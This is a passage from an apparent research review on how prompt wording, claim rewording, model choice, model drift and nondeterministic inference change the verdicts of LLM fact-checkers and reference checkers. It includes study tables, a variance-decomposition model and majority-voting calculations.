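The detailed prompt also changes much more than the wording of the short one. It takes the model through five steps: summarize the study, interpret the claim, find the relevant parts of the study, choose a verdict and justify it. In the third step, the model must look for parts of the study that support the claim, "if any", and for parts that the claim has "distorted or exaggerated". The second request omits "if any", so it assumes that the claim distorts something. That is true of every claim in this dataset, but the assumption could lead a model to reject an accurate claim.

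The dataset contains no accurate claims, so a verifier that always answered "incorrect" would score 100%. When the models judged the claims from memory, with a separate prompt and without being given the study, they labeled between 77% and 85% of them "incorrect". Each model did so more often than under any combination of prompt and evidence. The models may have seen published reviews of these claims in training, or they may tend to reject health claims of this kind. Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest adding claims that the evidence supports. Without such claims, we can't tell whether the detailed prompt made the models better at spotting misrepresentation or only more likely to say "incorrect".

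The last column of the table shows stability across runs. The detailed prompt raised it for all three models with both kinds of evidence, by 1 point (GPT-5 with the full study) to 18 points (GPT-5 with passages, from 77% to 95%). Part of this gain probably comes from the models nearly ceasing to answer "not enough information", since a model that rarely uses a label can't often switch between it and another. Ghafoor and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 may have run at their default settings, since neither reportedly lets users change the temperature.

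With the detailed prompt and the full study, Opus 4.7 gave each claim the same verdict in all three runs, yet it labeled only 44.6% of the false claims "incorrect". It accepted another 38.6%, and repeating the request would not have revealed those errors.

### Comparing prompt styles

*Beyond Verdicts* compares only two prompts. *Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (Serafeimidi, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, tests eight prompt templates on two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Serafeimidi identified seven prompt styles in the research literature, dropped one that required several models to debate, and added two variants of her own. She used 350 numerical claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, drawn from the QuanTemp dataset, and 150 claims from HOVER.

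One template gives the model the claim and evidence with only the question "Thoughts?", while others assign it the role of an expert fact-checker, instruct it to think step by step or include worked examples. The rest have the model analyze the evidence first. In the "correlation" template, for instance, the model chooses among seven descriptions of how the evidence relates to the claim, from "definitely supports" to "has no relation".

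| Dataset | Model | Most accurate template | Least accurate template | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuanTemp | GPT-4o-mini | Correlation, 69.4% | Questions about the claim, 54.9% | 14.5 points |
| QuanTemp | Llama 3.1 8B | Expert role, 58.9% | Questions about the claim, 49.7% | 9.2 points |
| HOVER | Llama 3.1 8B | Worked examples, 63.3% | Three arguments for and three against, 38.0% | 25.3 points |

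On HOVER, GPT-4o-mini's best template was also the one with worked examples, at 65.3%, and its spread was no more than about 10 points.

Even if all eight templates were equally good, chance would produce some spread between the best and worst scores. If any two templates differed in correctness on 30% of claims, that spread would average about 9 points on 150 claims and 6 points on 350. The spreads for Llama (25 points) and GPT-4o-mini (14.5 points) are well above this, but those for the other two models could be largely noise. Each model also answered each claim only once per template, so some of the disagreement between templates may be run-to-run variance. Llama's scores were also low because it often ignored the required answer format when the instructions were complicated.

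The template that asks questions about the claim had the lowest accuracy on QuanTemp with both models, but this may reflect missing evidence as much as the questions. The template works in two requests, and the second includes the claim and the model's answers but not the evidence, so the model can't look there for anything the questions missed.

Serafeimidi also added a sentence to each template stating that the claim "is considered" true, false or conflicting. When the sentence wrongly labelled QuanTemp claims false, GPT-4o-mini gave the same label to 47% to 73% of them under most templates, and Llama to 38% to 68%. Wrongly labelling claims true had much less effect, with rates of 8% to 24% under all but one template. These rates include errors the models would have made without the added sentence. The question template was among the most resistant, with rates below 30% for both models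 even when the sentence labelled claims false. This may be because the added sentence appears only in the first request, and the model chooses its verdict in the second.

An older experiment makes it easier to compare the effect of the prompt with that of the claim. *Take (No) Chances* (Vziatysheva and Makhortykh, 2024) tested five openly available models on three claims about migration and unemployment in Switzerland, with no evidence supplied and the temperature set to zero. Each claim appeared in ten prompts. One was a plain question. The other nine added an opinion on migration or presented the user as a journalist or a voter, each in a neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning version. Ten repeats of every prompt produced 1,493 usable answers.

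Average accuracy was 66.7% for the plain question, 56.9% with an added opinion, 53.7% for the journalist and 68.4% for the voter. Accuracy varied far more between claims. It was 100% for one false claim, 71.2% for the other, and 10.2% for the true claim that nearly half of all unemployed people in Switzerland are foreigners. Qwen-2.5-72B gave each claim the same verdict under every prompt and in every repeat, and was wrong about the true claim all 100 times.

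Vziatysheva and Makhortykh report statistically significant differences between the four kinds of prompt, but their test treats all 1,493 answers as independent. Repeats of the same prompt almost always agreed, with an average agreement of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Counting each set of ten repeats once would reduce their test statistic from 25.2 to about 2.5, below the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. With only three claims, the experiment provides good evidence that repeats agree at temperature zero, but little evidence about which prompt is best.

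### Edits that should leave the verdict alone

Other experiments keep the instructions fixed and edit the claim. If an edit preserves the meaning, the correct verdict stays the same, so a changed verdict indicates instability. If an edit makes a true claim false, a verifier that still calls it true is wrong. A robustness score that mixes the two kinds of edit is hard to interpret.

*FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) made 16 kinds of edit to about 10,000 claims from FEVER, a dataset of short claims about Wikipedia content. The edits included typos, synonyms, repeated words and "leet" spelling, in which digits replace similar-looking letters. The evidence stayed the same. The models labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and each class had the same number of claims. The table gives accuracy in percent for three prompts: one with instructions only, one that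 adds "Think step by step", and one with six worked examples.

| Model | Prompt | Original claims | Synonyms | Typos | Heavy leet spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Instructions only | 72.7 | 69.7 | 67.0 | 46.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Step by step | 81.1 | 75.1 | 73.5 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Worked examples | 83.8 | 81.2 | 78.2 | 43.0 |
| Gemma 7B | Instructions only | 77.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 50.9 |
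| Gemma 7B | Step by step | 72.1 | 65.4 | 62.9 | 44.3 |
| Gemma 7B | Worked examples | 61.3 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Instructions only | 57.4 | 46.8 | 44.2 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Worked examples | 66.6 | 63.2 | 59.0 | 38.2 |

On the original claims, "think step by step" raised Mistral's accuracy by 8 points and lowered Gemma's by 5, while worked examples raised Mistral's by 11 and lowered Gemma's by 16. Higher accuracy didn't bring more stability. Synonyms lowered Mistral's accuracy by 6 points with step-by-step prompting and by 3 with instructions only, although it remained more accurate with step-by-step prompting. Heavy leet spelling brought every model's accuracy much closer to the 33% expected from random guessing.

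The drops for lighter edits are harder to trust. With instructions only, Llama lost about 10 points whether the edit turned "did not" into "didn't" or did the reverse. It also lost 10 or 11 points when numbers became words or adjectives became synonyms. Many claims contain nothing for one of these edits to change, so four nearly equal losses suggest a shared cause, perhaps in how the program prepared the edited text. Mamta and Cocarascu also report an "attack success rate", but in most cases it equals the relative fall in accuracy, so it misses verdict changes that cancel out.

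Some of the edits change the claim's meaning. One synonym edit turned the film title *A Good Day to Die Hard* into "A nice Day to Die Hard". A character swap turned 1997 into 1979 in a claim about the release year of *No Way Out*. Llama and Gemma then answered "refuted", which was correct for the edited claim but was counted as a failure.

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested more natural changes on 11 openly available models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. They had an LLM rewrite claims from scientific papers, for example to correct the grammar, improve the flow, impress reviewers or sound more cautious. Each claim appeared once with its original evidence, a table or figure that supported it, and once with an altered version that refuted it. The models judged each pairing ten times at a temperature of 1, and Wu and colleagues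 took the majority verdict.

Most changes in accuracy were too small to be statistically significant. Correcting the grammar changed the majority verdict on 3% to 12% of claims, depending on the model and the evidence, and no kind of rewriting changed more than 17%. Some of these verdicts would probably have changed without any rewriting, because even the majority verdict from ten runs can vary on a close claim. Wu and colleagues don't report a second set of runs on the original wording for comparison.

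A few changes were extreme. One model never accepted the claim that results "indicated" more bacterial categories in clinical samples than in cultures. It accepted the claim in nine of ten runs when a more cautious version said the results "suggested" a greater number.

Rewriting claims in cautious language made all 11 models more likely to answer "support", by 2 to 6 percentage points when the evidence supported the claim and by 2 to 9 points when the evidence refuted it. Some of that shift may be justified, since "roughly 30%" is easier to support than "30%". When Wu and colleagues removed rewrites that put a hedge next to a number or comparison, most of the shift remained in the one model they checked. But four researchers who compared rewrites with the originals considered the meaning preserved in only 82% of their judgments, so even careful rewriting doesn't fully separate style from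 content.

The description of the speaker can also affect a verdict. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) gave six models identical statements and varied only whether the speaker's job title was neutral, male or female. Between 5.8% and 23.6% of the true-or-false verdicts changed, depending on the model and the pair of titles. Each verdict was the majority over several runs, so random sampling is less likely to explain the changes.

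### Edits that should change the verdict

A verifier that ignores small differences in wording could score perfectly on meaning-preserving edits but would miss small differences that matter. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) edited numbers in claims from QuanTemp to test whether verifiers can ignore harmless differences and still notice important ones. Some edits kept a true claim true, such as changing "25 percent" to "between 20 and 30 percent". Others made it false, such as changing "25 percent" to "between 30 and 40 percent".

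The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for true claims before editing and after each kind of range edit. The last column averages the results for the two edits. Three rows show Gemini 2.5 Flash under different prompts: instructions only, one true and one false worked example, and a set of examples in which an altered number made the claim false.

| Model and prompt | Original claim (true) | Range includes the figure (true) | Range excludes the figure (false) | Average for edited claims |
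|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, instructions only | 76.2 | 73.4 | 92.0 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 80.0 | 55.3 | 91.5 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructions only | 85.4 | 79.8 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructions only | 82.7 | 43.9 | 93.1 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one true and one false example | 85.0 | 70.7 | 85.6 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, altered-number examples | 81.9 | 53.2 | 94.7 | 73.9 |

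With instructions only, Gemini rejected almost every wrong range but also more than half of the correct ones. It would therefore rank best in the table if scored only on edits that should change the verdict, and worst if scored only on edits that shouldn't. Adding one true and one false example made it accept correct ranges much more often and wrong ranges slightly more often. The examples changed how strictly Gemini judged a match, as the *MiniCheck* and guidance templates did for o4-mini.

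The altered-number examples similarly affected how strictly models judged individual figures. In one case, a claim gave $330,000 where the evidence gave $300,000. With instructions only, the model treated the difference as minor, but with the examples added, it treated the difference as a reason to answer "false". The prompt had in effect set the permitted margin of error, which the word "true" does not specify.

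Aarnes and Setty report large drops in accuracy after edits that make a claim false, but they calculate each drop by comparing recall on the original true claims with recall on the edited false ones. A verifier that tends to answer "false" can therefore appear to improve. GPT-5 appeared to gain 16 points when a claim's figure was replaced with a range that excluded it, because it was better at rejecting those edited claims than at confirming the originals.

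The largest losses came from two edits whose correct verdict is debatable. When "#" signs replaced the digits of a number, GPT-5 answered "false" only 20% of the time. Models often treated the signs as placeholders and filled in the figure from the evidence. When "4%" became "-4%", GPT-5 answered "false" 33% of the time. Models often took the minus sign for a typo, as a human editor might. Repairing damaged text this way can be a fault or a convenience, depending on the job.

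### How large the effects are, and which way they go

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims, keeping the prompt the same and changing the evidence. Accuracy was 87% with the correct evidence, 81% with none, and 38% with evidence from a simple keyword-based search. Among the wording effects above, only the increases in *Beyond Verdicts* come close to this 49-point range, and they depend largely on keeping "not enough information" separate from "incorrect". Better search may therefore improve a verifier that finds its own evidence more than better wording would.

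The size of a wording effect also depends on how much else in the task changes. Wu and colleagues' grammar corrections come closest to pure rewording, and they changed at most about one verdict in eight. Serafeimidi's templates, which also changed the order of the steps and sometimes what the model could see, produced spreads of up to 25 points. However, her models were small, and no study here reworded only the instructions while keeping the procedure, label definitions and evidence the same. Rewording an otherwise unchanged template could affect a claim verifier much less than these spreads suggest.

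No general rule predicts which way a rewording will change a verifier's results. Models tend to follow a wording that leans toward one verdict, as they did with cautious claims and with the sentence calling a claim false. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) reports a smaller effect of this kind in a system that first writes a hypothetical fact-check and uses it to search for evidence. Slanting those texts in favor of the claim moved 4% of verdicts from "refuted" to "supported", while the system's overall score dropped only from 0.52 to 0.48. When the wording has no obvious lean, the effect can depend on the model, as it did when "Think step by step" helped Mistral and hurt Gemma. Developers therefore need to retest a template that performs well with one verifier, on both supported and unsupported claims, before using it with another.

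## Comparisons between models

Two models can differ widely even under the same prompt. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured this on bibliographic references, a narrow kind of claim that a paper with a given title, authors and venue exists. It mixed genuine references with "hallucinated" ones, which contained invented or altered details. Twelve models, with no evidence to consult, labelled each reference from memory as valid, hallucinated or uncertain.

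The main test set has 1,119 references, of which 606 are hallucinated. The models all received the same prompt, with the temperature set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Their false-positive rates (the share of genuine references wrongly flagged) ranged from 5% to 70%. The table shows percentages for six of the twelve models, all queried in May 2026. The last column comes from a separate set of papers published in 2024 and 2025.

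| Model | Hallucinated references caught | Genuine references flagged | Balanced accuracy | Genuine references flagged, recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 5 | 71 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75 | 7 | 84 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 | 13 | 83 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61 | 15 | 73 | 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84 | 41 | 71 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91 | 70 | 60 | 76 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 have the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-5.1 flags eight times as many genuine references. Much of the difference between models is therefore in how strict they are. This strictness matters a lot in practice because most references are genuine. If 2% of the references in a batch were hallucinated, about one in six of Gemini's flags would be correct, compared with one in 39 of DeepSeek's.

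The gaps between models also depend on the claims. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 are 55 points apart on the older papers and level on the recent ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to models treating unfamiliar papers as fabricated. The two Claude models held steady, possibly because they had seen the recent papers in training. However, Opus 4.7 also accepted most of the genuine papers whose authors it couldn't name.

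Giving models a tool for looking up papers can also shrink the gaps between them, but not always by improving the weaker model. When Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 could both call the same reference-checking tool, they wrongly flagged 43% and 47% of genuine references, respectively. Both caught at least 98% of the hallucinated references, but Sonnet flagged more than three times as many genuine ones with the tool as it had from memory.

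### Does the prompt change which model looks best?

Kim and colleagues also ran four models with four prompts on 150 references, mostly to papers from 2021 to 2023. The default prompt defines 14 ways a reference can be wrong. The second prompt omits that list, the third encourages the model to answer "uncertain", and the fourth is a shortened version. The table gives the false-positive rate in percent, with balanced accuracy in brackets. Both measures exclude references on which the model answered "uncertain".

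| Model | Default | No list of errors | Encourages "uncertain" | Shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.1 (89) | 10.1 (82) | 1.5 (83) | 7.4 (84) |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.0 (67) | 42.0 (69) | 25.0 (78) | 21.2 (75) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.9 (54) | 76.8 (59) | 60.0 (64) | 66.7 (61) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 (67) | 8.7 (64) | 8.7 (65) | 10.1 (61) |

The largest change from the default prompt was 37 points for GPT-5.1, 30 for DeepSeek, 11 for Sonnet and 4 for Gemini. Run-to-run variance is unlikely to explain GPT-5.1's change, since three identical runs on 150 references differed on only one. Every alternative prompt made every model flag fewer references, including fewer hallucinated ones. A long list of possible errors probably encourages models to find one.

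Kim and colleagues found that the order of these four models changed little between prompts. They ranked the models separately by false-positive rate, by the share of hallucinated references caught, and by F1, a score that combines that share with the proportion of flags that are correct. The average rank correlation between prompts was 0.90 on each measure, which is the value expected if two neighboring models swapped places under one of the four prompts. They report only one swap, a near-tie on F1 between GPT-5.1 (0.794) and Sonnet (0.793), but their results contain two more, one on each of the other measures. In the false-positive swap, Sonnet flagged seven genuine references and Gemini six.

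The correlation of 0.90 makes the case for testing with a single prompt look stronger than it is, because the four models differ so much in accuracy that even large shifts leave most of their ranking unchanged. Sonnet has the highest balanced accuracy under all four prompts, but its lead over GPT-5.1 ranges from more than 20 points to 5, depending on the prompt. With 150 references, a 5-point gap could be chance. GPT-5.1 and Gemini are level under the default prompt but 14 points apart under the shortened one. The choice of prompt could therefore change whether Sonnet seems worth a higher price.

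This ranking no longer held when Kim and colleagues added a warning for recent papers, instructing the model to answer "uncertain" if a paper might be newer than its training data or if it couldn't confidently recall the paper. Sonnet's false-positive rate fell from 19% to 10%, while GPT-5.1's fell from 76% to zero and Qwen3-235B's from 81% to zero. By that rate alone, Sonnet would drop from first place to third. But GPT-5.1 answered "uncertain" for 94% of the references and Qwen for all but about one, so neither was still verifying references in any useful way. Sonnet did so for 49% of the recent references and only 9% of the older ones, which is closer to the intended behavior. The warning had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still flagged 47% of the genuine papers.

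The effect of a prompt depends on the model that receives it, which statisticians call an interaction between prompt and model. This can decide the ranking when models perform similarly. In the health-claim experiment by Ghafoor and colleagues, the detailed prompt moved GPT-5 from behind Qwen3-32B to narrowly ahead of it when the models had the full study. On general benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases, counting any change of order, however small the gap.

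A better prompt can also make up part of the difference between a weak model and a strong one. Kim and colleagues ran an automated search for a better prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and tested the result on 831 new references. Its false-positive rate fell from 47% to 22%, close to the 21% that Opus 4.7 reached with the default prompt. But Haiku caught only 75% of the hallucinated references, down from 87%, while Opus caught 90%. Balanced accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, compared with 85% for Opus. (Kim and colleagues didn't optimize a prompt for Opus, which might have widened the gap again.)

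### The same model name, four months later

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Kim and colleagues repeated their main test of the two Claude models in September 2026, with the same prompt, references, temperature and seed as in May.

| Model | Hallucinated references caught, May | September | Genuine references flagged, May | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.1% | 91.6% | 12.7% | 16.1% |
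| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.2% | 90.6% | 7.2% | 15.4% |

Both models caught many more hallucinated references, and Opus flagged twice as many genuine ones. Their F1 scores were almost the same in both months, with Opus ahead by 0.3 points in May and Sonnet ahead by 0.3 points in September, so Kim and colleagues decline to rank them.

The requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to model providers, so the cause could be a change to the models or to how OpenRouter served them. A developer who tested one prompt in May and another in September would have mistaken this drift for an effect of wording. Prompts or models being compared therefore have to be tested in the same period.

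### Five models that search the web

HALLMARK covers only references. For *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the fact-checking company Lenz used 1,000 recent claims that people had submitted to its website. Five models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research) rated each claim as true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false. All five received the same prompt and could search the web.

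All five models agreed on 37% of the 997 claims with five usable verdicts. On 23% of claims, at least two models gave verdicts two or more steps apart, and on 3%, one model answered "true" and another "false". Krippendorff's alpha, calculated so that larger gaps count as more disagreement, was 0.77.

The 63% figure partly reflects the number of models. Pairs of models gave the same verdict on 49% to 76% of claims, with an average of 63%. A person who switched from one model to another would get a different label on about 37% of claims, and the new label would often be one step from the old one.

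Many of the one-step differences come from how the models use the scale. Gemini answered "true" for 60% of claims and "mostly true" for 7%, while Sonar answered "true" for 32% and "mostly true" for 28%. The combined share of these labels ranges only from 60% to 73% across the five models. A verifier with a two-label scale would avoid many of these small disagreements, but models would still disagree about whether some claims are basically right.

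Each model rated every claim only once, so the results also include run-to-run variance. If five copies of one model each departed from their usual verdict 18% of the time, independently of each other, they would all give the usual verdict on only 37% of claims ($0.82^5 = 0.37$). Lenz found the same rate of unanimity among five different models. Run-to-run variance can't explain all of the disagreement, because copies of one model wouldn't differ by 28 points in how often they answer "true", as these models did. But without repeat runs, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement, which affected 63% of claims, would remain if this variance were removed.

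The models also found their own evidence, so some disagreements may come from different search results. After failed requests, Claude Opus 4.8 supplied about 140 of the verdicts recorded for Fable 5. In ten of the 5,000 runs, a model cited Lenz's published verdict on the claim it was judging.

Because the claims have no independently established correct answers, the results measure disagreement, not accuracy. *Beyond Benchmarks* treats the disagreement as a lower limit on error, on the grounds that only one verdict per claim can be the most accurate. That holds when the verdicts are "true" and "false", but it's doubtful when they are "true" and "mostly true", since either label may be reasonable. Lenz also has a commercial interest in showing that one chatbot isn't enough to check a fact, although it has published the claims, verdicts and code.

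### How to rank wording against model choice

Lenz used one prompt, so its results don't show how wording affects verdicts. Kim and colleagues varied both the model and the prompt, which allows a rough comparison of their effects. Their agreement figures for the default prompt on the full test set imply that pairs of the four models in the prompt test disagreed on about a third of references on average. Moving from the default prompt to another changed 17% of verdicts. This suggests that the choice of model mattered more than the prompt, but that depends on which models we compare. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on only about 13% of references. Changing the prompt for GPT-5.1 altered 26% of its verdicts, about as many as replacing GPT-5.1 with Sonnet would have.

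Some prompts changed the task, by encouraging the model to answer "uncertain" or by removing the definitions of what counts as an error, so they weren't just rewordings of each other. Apart from the GPT-5.1 repeats, each combination of model and prompt was run only once. How much model choice appears to matter relative to the prompt also depends on how different the chosen models and prompts are. For example, comparing four very different models with four mild paraphrases would make model choice look decisive.

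A fair test would run every prompt with every model on the same claims, several times each, with the evidence fixed. For example, 300 claims, six equivalent prompts, four models and three runs would take 21,600 requests. The variance model from earlier then needs extra terms for the model $m$:

$$Y_{cpmr} = \mu + C_c + P_p + M_m + (CP)_{cp} + (CM)_{cm} + (PM)_{pm} + (CPM)_{cpm} + R_{cpmr}$$

Here $Y$ should be 1 when the verdict is "supported" and 0 otherwise, whether or not the verdict is correct. If $Y$ recorded correctness, a stricter prompt's effects on supported and unsupported claims could cancel out. $M_m$ is a model's general tendency to answer "supported", $(CM)_{cm}$ is its departure from that tendency on a particular claim, and $(PM)_{pm}$ is the interaction between prompt and model.

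With two labels, these variances translate directly into changed verdicts. If $D$ is the share of verdicts that differ when only the prompt, only the model or nothing but the run changes, then

$$D_{\text{prompt}} = 2(\sigma^2_P + \sigma^2_{CP} + \sigma^2_{PM} + \sigma^2_{CPM} + \sigma^2_R)$$

$$D_{\text{model}} = 2(\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{CM} + \sigma^2_{PM} + \sigma^2_{CPM} + \sigma^2_R)$$

$$D_{\text{run}} = 2\sigma^2_R$$

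Suppose repeating a request changes 5% of verdicts, rewording it changes 12%, and switching models changes 20%. Subtracting the 5% that would have changed anyway leaves 7 points for wording and 15 for model choice. To find out whether the best-scoring model depends on the prompt, researchers would also calculate each model's balanced accuracy under every prompt.

The result would apply mainly to the models tested. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* gives a simulated example with three models, in which the 95% interval for the variance between models ran from about a quarter of the estimate to more than 50 times that estimate. Prompts are easier to add than models, and the tutorial recommends using six to ten wordings that two experts have confirmed as equivalent.

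Messing ran a design of this kind on safety judgments and found that the choice of judge mattered far more than wording. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for a further 16.7% of the variance in the average score. Messing's projections also suggest that the full design is needed only once. Using three prompts and three judges without repeats would cut the standard error of the average by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one of each. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as one prompt and one judge, and reduce the error by only about another 5%.

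## Repeated identical requests, and voting as a remedy

Identical requests can return different verdicts, most obviously because the model samples its output at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random sampling, but hosted models still vary because of how computers round numbers and how servers process requests from many users at once.

### Why verdicts vary at temperature zero

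A model's scores come from long sums, and the processor rounds as it adds, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose the processor keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Such differences are usually harmless, but when two tokens have almost the same score, they can determine which one scores higher.

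Researchers disagree about what changes the order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, pointed to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). Horace He's technical account for Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), quotes that explanation and calls it incomplete, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time. The account attributes the changes to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the software splits up the sums. That number depends on how busy the server is, so the same request can produce different rounding errors a minute later.

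He tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When He switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, this software slowed processing from 26 to 42 seconds. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed is not a substitute, because the seed controls only the random draws.

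Long answers give rounding errors more chances to affect the result. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, which is fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems. For the two models that didn't write out long reasoning, it was just under 2 points. With the more precise 32-bit format, the variation on this test disappeared for all four models. A verifier that reasons before giving a verdict is therefore more likely to be affected by rounding errors than one that outputs only a label.

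Most differences in the text don't change the verdict. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. In the task most like claim verification, the models judged whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, a question with two possible answers. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of these questions, although its full text was identical on only 46%. The other models' answers matched on 85% to 98%. On college mathematics questions with four options, GPT-4o's answers matched on only 50%. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its output didn't vary, which fits He's explanation.

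### How often repeated verdicts change

The most detailed repeated-run experiment tested preferences rather than claims. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Abel Yagubyan had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, decide which of two chatbot answers was better. Across 29 tasks, each model judged each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1. The average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. In the task-level results, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 11 tasks and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 14, although the paper's summary gives 8 and 10. Each model had a flip rate above 20% on eight tasks. The highest was 56%, which is possible because a judge could also declare a tie.

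At temperature zero, with ten trials per pair, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching. For GPT-4.1-mini, changes in answer order are at least as likely an explanation. All its flips came from seven tasks, where the flip rate averaged about 33%, which is a lot for rounding errors to cause. Yagubyan's main experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between trials. If the zero-temperature test did the same, the requests weren't identical, and a judge that always picked the first answer would appear to flip about half the time.

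*Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 15 judge models, measured run-to-run variation and the effect of answer order separately. On two sets of answer pairs, individual runs of GPT-4o-mini differed from its majority verdict 2.5% and 6.1% of the time, while swapping the order of the answers changed 13% and 38% of its verdicts. Shuffling the answer order could therefore account for much of the 13.3% in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. A claim verifier doesn't compare two answers, so it doesn't have this source of instability.

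The pairs were also deliberately chosen to be close in quality. The two answers in a pair averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately, and a judge can reasonably pick either answer when neither is better. The 14% flip rate is therefore a poor guide to how stable verdicts are in fact-checking, where many claims are clearly supported or clearly not. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that judges agreed with themselves far more on SummaC, which tests whether summaries are faithful to their sources, than on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. On MT-Bench, even the most consistent judge in the study, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61% of cases.

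Yes-or-no verdicts seem to be steadier, though not always. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialized decision model called Jev judged whether answers met the criteria in a grading rubric. Over five runs on one dataset, it changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of cases. In all of those cases, its average probability for "met" was between 0.4 and 0.6. Luna, an LLM judge in the same paper, repeated its judgment on only 71 of 82 cases (87%).

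Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, tested a task closer to verification from memory. They asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from published business studies was true or false, and scored the answers against the studies' findings. In 2025, with GPT-5 mini, ChatGPT gave the same verdict all ten times on 86.8% of hypotheses, up from 80.2% with GPT-3.5 a year earlier.

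### What majority voting does

The usual remedy is to repeat the request and take the most common verdict. If each run independently returns the usual verdict with probability $q$, the probability that a majority of $N$ runs returns it (for odd $N$ and two labels) is

$$P_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} q^k (1-q)^{N-k}$$

With $q = 0.86$, a majority vote over three runs gives the usual verdict about 95% of the time. All three runs give it with probability $0.86^3 = 0.636$, and exactly two do with probability $3 \times 0.86^2 \times 0.14 = 0.311$. Five votes give 98%. The table shows how much this depends on the flip rate.

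| Flip rate of the claim | One run | Three votes | Five votes | Eleven votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 14% | 86% | 95% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 45% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |

The average flip rate in *The Coin Flip Judge?* was also about 14%, but Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 trials rather than three to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time on average, because few tasks had a flip rate near the average. Many never flipped, so voting couldn't improve them, and others had verdicts so evenly split that 11 votes hardly helped. Applying the formula to each task's own flip rate (and ignoring ties) gives average agreement with the 50-trial verdict of 90% for three votes and 93% for 11, close to Yagubyan's results. About nine in ten of the mismatches that remain after 11 votes come from the 11 task-judge combinations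 (of 58) with flip rates above 35%.

Repeating every request 11 times would be wasteful. Yagubyan suggests screening all items with 5 to 10 trials and running 20 to 50 on the borderline ones. For a claim with a flip rate of 45%, though, even 50 votes would be too few, since a 95% chance of recovering the verifier's usual verdict takes about 270. A fact-checker would learn more from knowing that its verdicts are split almost evenly than from seeing the majority verdict.

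### When the usual verdict is wrong

Voting makes the usual verdict more likely, whether or not it is right. Taking the majority of three votes raises a verifier's chance of being right from 80% to about 90% on one claim, but lowers it from 20% to about 10% on another. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of claim, voting would make the verdicts steadier and leave accuracy unchanged.

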